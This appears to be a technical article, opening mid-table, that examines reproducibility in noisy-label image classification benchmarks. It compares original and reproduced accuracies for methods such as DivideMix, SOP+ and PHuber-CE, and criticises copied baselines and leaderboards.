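| Co-teaching+ | 83.26 ± 0.17 | 82.36 ± 0.04 | 57.88 ± 0.24 | 55.46 ± 0.34 |
| VolMinNet | 80.53 ± 0.20 | 80.87 ± 0.25 | 57.80 ± 0.31 | 58.30 ± 0.05 |
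| CAL | 85.36 ± 0.16 | 84.82 ± 0.23 | 61.73 ± 0.42 | 60.13 ± 0.33 |
| ELR | 83.58 ± 1.13 | 87.89 ± 0.14 | 58.94 ± 0.92 | 63.72 ± 0.38 |
| ELR+ | 91.09 ± 1.60 | 91.75 ± 0.06 | 66.72 ± 0.07 | 67.87 ± 0.07 |
| PES | 92.68 ± 0.22 | 92.58 ± 0.05 | 70.36 ± 0.33 | 70.32 ± 0.28 |
| DivideMix | 92.56 ± 0.42 | 93.10 ± 0.10 | 71.13 ± 0.48 | 70.91 ± 0.09 |
| SOP+ | 93.24 ± 0.21 | 92.89 ± 0.09 | 67.81 ± 0.23 | 63.88 ± 0.32 |

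Cross-entropy originally ranked last of the ten methods on both the Worst labels and CIFAR-100N. In the reproduction, it ranks seventh on the Worst labels and sixth on CIFAR-100N. Co-teaching+ originally led cross-entropy by 5.6 points on the Worst labels but trails it by 1.55 points in the reproduction. DivideMix stayed at least nine points ahead of both methods.

DivideMix, PES, ELR+ and SOP+ lead in both studies. On the five noisy label sets of CIFAR-10N, each method's scores differ by at most 0.7 points between the two studies. Their order is less stable. On the Worst labels, SOP+ ranked first in the earlier study but second, behind DivideMix, in the later one.

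Ten methods form 45 pairs, and on the Worst labels, eight of those pairs changed order in the reproduction. Six of those eight gaps were significant in the original data under an uncorrected Welch's test. A reversal on clean CIFAR-100 is even clearer. PES originally beat DivideMix by 77.92 ± 0.04 to 76.94 ± 0.22, a lead of almost ten standard errors, but in the reproduction DivideMix wins by 78.22 to 77.77.

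DivideMix's lead over PES on CIFAR-100N persisted in another team's results, at 0.59 points compared with 0.77 originally. The original lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so this second result is useful evidence. Its strength depends on the number of runs, which was not reported. With five runs of each method, the new lead would be significant on its own under Welch's test, and with three it would narrowly miss significance.

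### What the standard deviation leaves out

Co-teaching's accuracy on the Worst labels had a standard deviation of 0.13 points across the five original runs, but its reproduced mean is 2.9 points below the original mean. These figures don't contradict each other, because the spread of the original runs couldn't reflect the effect of changing the network design, learning-rate schedule, training length, type of augmentation or code base, which all five runs shared.

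Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of a method's average accuracy across the set-ups that different teams might choose. If one paper reports method A and another reports method B, the variance of the gap between their means is approximately

$$\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2+\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}.$$

Welch's test includes only the last two terms, which are also the only ones that shrink with more runs.

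Two studies are enough for a rough estimate of $\tau$. If seeds contribute little, the squared difference between a method's two means should average $2\tau^2$. Across the ten methods on the Worst labels, the root-mean-square difference is 2.6 points, so $\tau$ is about 1.8. For the four leading methods alone, it is 0.46 points, so $\tau$ is about 0.33. With the smaller $\tau$, a lead of one top method over another from a different paper would have to be about 0.9 points to exceed two standard errors, however many runs each paper used. On CIFAR-100N, the drop in SOP+ alone raises the required lead to about four points.

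Testing both methods in one paper helps us compare them if a change of set-up shifts their accuracies in the same direction. The accuracies of cross-entropy and Co-teaching shifted in opposite directions, so the gap between them changed by 9.1 points, more than either accuracy did. A set-up can therefore favour one method even when every method in the table uses it.

### Two puzzling entries

On clean CIFAR-10, the reproduction lists DivideMix at 95.51 ± 0.00. A deviation that rounds to zero means the runs got the same, or very nearly the same, number of test images right. DivideMix's other deviations in the table are between 0.06 and 0.11 points. If its true deviation on clean labels were 0.1 points, or ten images, three runs would get exactly the same score about once in a thousand experiments, and five runs far less often.

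The table has 88 entries, so a coincidence is possible, but there are simpler explanations. The entry may come from a single run, the runs may have used the same seed and produced identical networks, or the table may contain a mistake. Wei and colleagues' paper also lists CAL on clean CIFAR-100 as 75.67 ± 0.25 in one table and 75.67 ± 0.00 in another. The logs in Vovk's repository should show how the DivideMix entry arose. Until someone checks them, readers should treat its spread as unknown, since a zero in Welch's formula would make the mean look exact.

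The other unexplained result is SOP+ on CIFAR-100N, where accuracy fell from the published 67.81 ± 0.23 to 63.88 ± 0.32. Vovk gives no cause. The team's version of SOP+ stays within 0.5 points of the published accuracy on all five noisy CIFAR-10N sets and loses only 1.0 point on clean CIFAR-100, so the problem seems specific to noisy labels with 100 classes. One possible cause is a poor choice of the two extra learning rates that control how fast SOP learns its correction for each label. This would lower accuracy most where many labels need correcting. Another possible cause is a different network, because the original result used the 18-layer PreActResNet18.

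With this drop, SOP+ goes from leading ELR+ by 1.1 points in the published figures to trailing it by 4.0 in the reproduction, where SOP+ barely beats plain ELR.

Wei and colleagues' longer table lists SOP+'s scores, 93.24% on the Worst labels and 67.81% on CIFAR-100N, under the name "SOP". The reproduction tested plain SOP separately and got 83.66% and 56.17%, so a reader who took the row to mean plain SOP would overestimate its accuracy by about ten points.

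### When the baseline was too weak

An earlier reproduction found even larger shifts. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, repeated a 2020 study by Menon and colleagues that proposed a change to cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the training label. Its slope is $-1/p$, so an image whose label seems very unlikely, perhaps because it is wrong, can have a huge effect on the weights. The new objective, PHuber-CE, replaces the steep part of the curve with a straight line:

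$$\ell(p)=\begin{cases}-\tau p+\log\tau+1 & \text{if } p\le 1/\tau\\ -\log p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is a setting of the method, unrelated to the deviation above. The slope is never steeper than $-\tau$. PHuber-GCE applies the same idea to GCE. The table shows accuracies with 60% symmetric noise.

| Objective | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, reproduced | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, reproduced |
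|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.6 | 44.0 | 11.4 | 26.7 |
| Cross-entropy with gradient clipping | 44.2 | 67.6 | 9.0 | 12.9 |
| PHuber-CE | 72.2 | 73.2 | 18.5 | 24.3 |
| GCE | 60.0 | 53.3 | 29.9 | 40.3 |
| PHuber-GCE | 62.6 | 54.3 | 31.5 | 42.2 |

On CIFAR-10, PHuber-CE kept its lead of about 30 points over cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, it went from 7.1 points ahead to 2.4 points behind, because the cross-entropy baseline gained 15 points. Mizrahi and colleagues then tried raising $\tau$ to 50. This brought PHuber-CE level with cross-entropy at 60% noise and 3.3 points ahead at 40%, so PHuber-CE may still help on CIFAR-100 with the right $\tau$.

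PHuber-GCE beat GCE on CIFAR-100 by 1.6 points originally and by 1.9 in the reproduction, although both scores rose by more than ten points. The two objectives are closely related, and the change of set-up seems to have affected them almost equally.

The shifts aren't explained by which labels were corrupted. Mizrahi and colleagues trained with four different noise realisations, three times each, and cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 averaged between 26.7% and 27.1%, far above the original 11.4%. They suspect the network, because Menon and colleagues had removed some early layers from a standard ResNet-50 and, when asked, could not say exactly which ones. The original paper also gave a weight decay ten times too large and left out the type of momentum, and the two teams used different software libraries. The results still differed after the original team supplied the corrected settings.

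MNIST is a milder case of the same problem. In the original paper, cross-entropy scored 91.1% with 60% noise, 6.7 points below PHuber-GCE. In the reproduction, both reach 98.0%. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that their results mostly support the original claims. That is fair for the claim that the new objectives can work well, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

### How strong can plain cross-entropy get?

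Kang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested how well cross-entropy performs with no special treatment of wrong labels. Their baseline, RegCE, adds three common techniques. It keeps the learning rate at 0.1 until the training loss stops falling, then cuts it to 1% of that value in one step and lowers it again a few epochs later. It trains on both mildly and strongly altered copies of the images. It tests the network using a running average of its weights.

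On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, plain cross-entropy reached 31.76% accuracy. Stronger augmentation alone raised that to 36.82%, weight averaging alone to 40.02%, and a new learning-rate schedule alone to 41.15%. All three together gave 47.82%. Papers often treat such choices as background details, but here each one raised accuracy by more than most new methods claim to.

The learning rate affects memorisation. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a network trained at a constant rate of 0.1 learned the correct labels while its loss on the wrong ones stayed high. At a rate of 0.001, it fitted the wrong labels faster. The schedule that Wei and colleagues describe uses a rate of 0.01 for the last 50 epochs, which may have given the network trained with plain cross-entropy time to memorise many wrong labels. If the reproduction used a different schedule, that could account for much of the six-point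 rise.

On CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, RegCE beats every baseline copied from other papers and leads the strongest, CTRR, by 3.4 to 8.7 points. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, its score of 92.23%, shown in bold, is only seven images ahead of CTRR's 92.16%, and the two scores come from different papers and different networks. With 80% noise, RegCE trails CTRR by 6.3 points, although the results are described in the text as comparable.

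The ablation also shows that a copied baseline can distort a comparison. On CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, the main table lists RegCE at 47.07%, 24 points above the 22.96% for cross-entropy, which was taken from an earlier paper. Almost nine of those points come from other differences between the set-ups, because Kang and colleagues' own network scored 31.76% before they added any of RegCE's three techniques. Even the two figures for full RegCE differ, at 47.07 ± 0.25 in the main table and 47.82 in the ablation.

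On CIFAR-N, Kang and colleagues report results only for RegCE+semi, an extended version of RegCE. It trains with RegCE for 100 epochs, then treats images with doubtful labels as unlabelled and continues for another 200 epochs with a semi-supervised method. It scores 94.80 ± 0.07 on the Worst labels and 74.28 ± 0.22 on CIFAR-100N, at least 1.7 points above both the original and the reproduced DivideMix scores. The lead is probably real, but it doesn't show that simple regularisation is enough on human labels, because RegCE+semi isn't a simple baseline.

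### Copied baselines

When papers copy baselines from several sources, the same method can appear with very different scores. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, the SOP paper lists cross-entropy at 51.43% in one table and 58.1% in another, although both captions specify ResNet-34. Kang and colleagues list it at 60.57% and 57.9%. The lowest and highest figures differ by nine points.

Reported accuracies for stronger methods also differ between papers. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, the accuracy of ELR+ is 60.8% in the SOP paper and 50.4 ± 0.8% in Kang and colleagues' table. RegCE+semi, at 66.4%, leads ELR+ by 5.6 percentage points using the first figure and by 16 using the second.

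Part of the difference may come from which epoch each source reported. The SOP paper's 95.8% for ELR+ on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise matches the best-epoch accuracy in the ELR paper, while Kang and colleagues list 94.9%. The noise may also differ. In the SOP paper, noise always changes a label to another class, while in the version Kang and colleagues describe, the new label can be the correct class, which lowers the actual share of wrong labels.

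Copying baselines also allows selective comparisons. The SOP paper takes its CIFAR-N baselines from Wei and colleagues and reports a gain over all of them. Its table leaves out DivideMix and PES, which score 71.13% and 70.36% on CIFAR-100N in Wei and colleagues' published results, higher than the 67.81% for SOP+.

A table's caption may not show that its results are averaged over different numbers of runs. The caption of Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-N table describes all entries as averages over three runs, but the baselines, copied from Wei and colleagues' leaderboard, are averages over five.

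### Leaderboards

Online leaderboards strip away most of the remaining context. HyperAI's *Learning With Noisy Labels On Cifar 100N* and HyperAI's *Learning With Noisy Labels On Cifar 10N Worst* rank methods by mean accuracy alone, with no deviations, run counts or networks. These are some of the entries:

| Method | CIFAR-100N | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| PGDF | 74.08 | 93.65 |
| ProMix | 73.39 | 96.16 |
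| PSSCL | 72.00 | 95.12 |
| DivideMix | 71.13 | 92.56 |
| SOP+ | 67.81 | 93.24 |
| ILL | 65.84 | 93.58 |

HyperAI attributes DivideMix's 71.13% to the DivideMix paper, but that paper came out in 2020, before CIFAR-N existed. The number comes from Wei and colleagues, who used ResNet-34. SOP+'s score comes from its own paper, which used a different network. ELR+ is next on the list, below SOP+, with 66.72%, also from Wei and colleagues. However, ELR+ scored higher than SOP+ in the one study where both were trained.

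Leaderboards can also be incomplete. RegCE+semi's 74.28% would put it first on CIFAR-100N, but it isn't listed. ProMix has 73.39% on the leaderboard but 73.8% in *XMix*, a difference as large as the lead that *XMix* reports over ProMix.

Some of the gaps are still informative. On the Worst labels, ProMix scores 3.6 points above DivideMix's original result and 3.1 above the reproduced one, while none of the four leading methods' scores changed by more than 0.7 points between the two studies. ProMix, as its authors trained it, therefore very probably does better than DivideMix. PGDF, ILL and SOP+ are within 0.41 points of each other, so a change of set-up could easily put them in any order.

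### Is it better to rerun the baselines?

Rerunning every baseline in one code base removes many of these differences, but it takes a lot of computing time and can introduce a new bias. A method's developers usually know how to tune it, but another team may not. Co-teaching scored 5.9 points lower on CIFAR-100N in the reproduction than in the published results, so a new method would look much better against the rerun, even if the rerun was careful. Copying published scores avoids the risk that a rival team put too little effort into the baselines, although Wei and colleagues' figures for most methods were themselves reruns by a third party.

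As a compromise that takes less compute, a paper can rerun one or two baselines in the new set-up and print the results next to the published scores. If a rerun matches the published score to within a few tenths of a point, the other copied scores become more credible, though the SOP+ results show that a match on one dataset doesn't guarantee a match on the next. If the two scores differ by more than the new method's lead, the copied scores can't support that lead.
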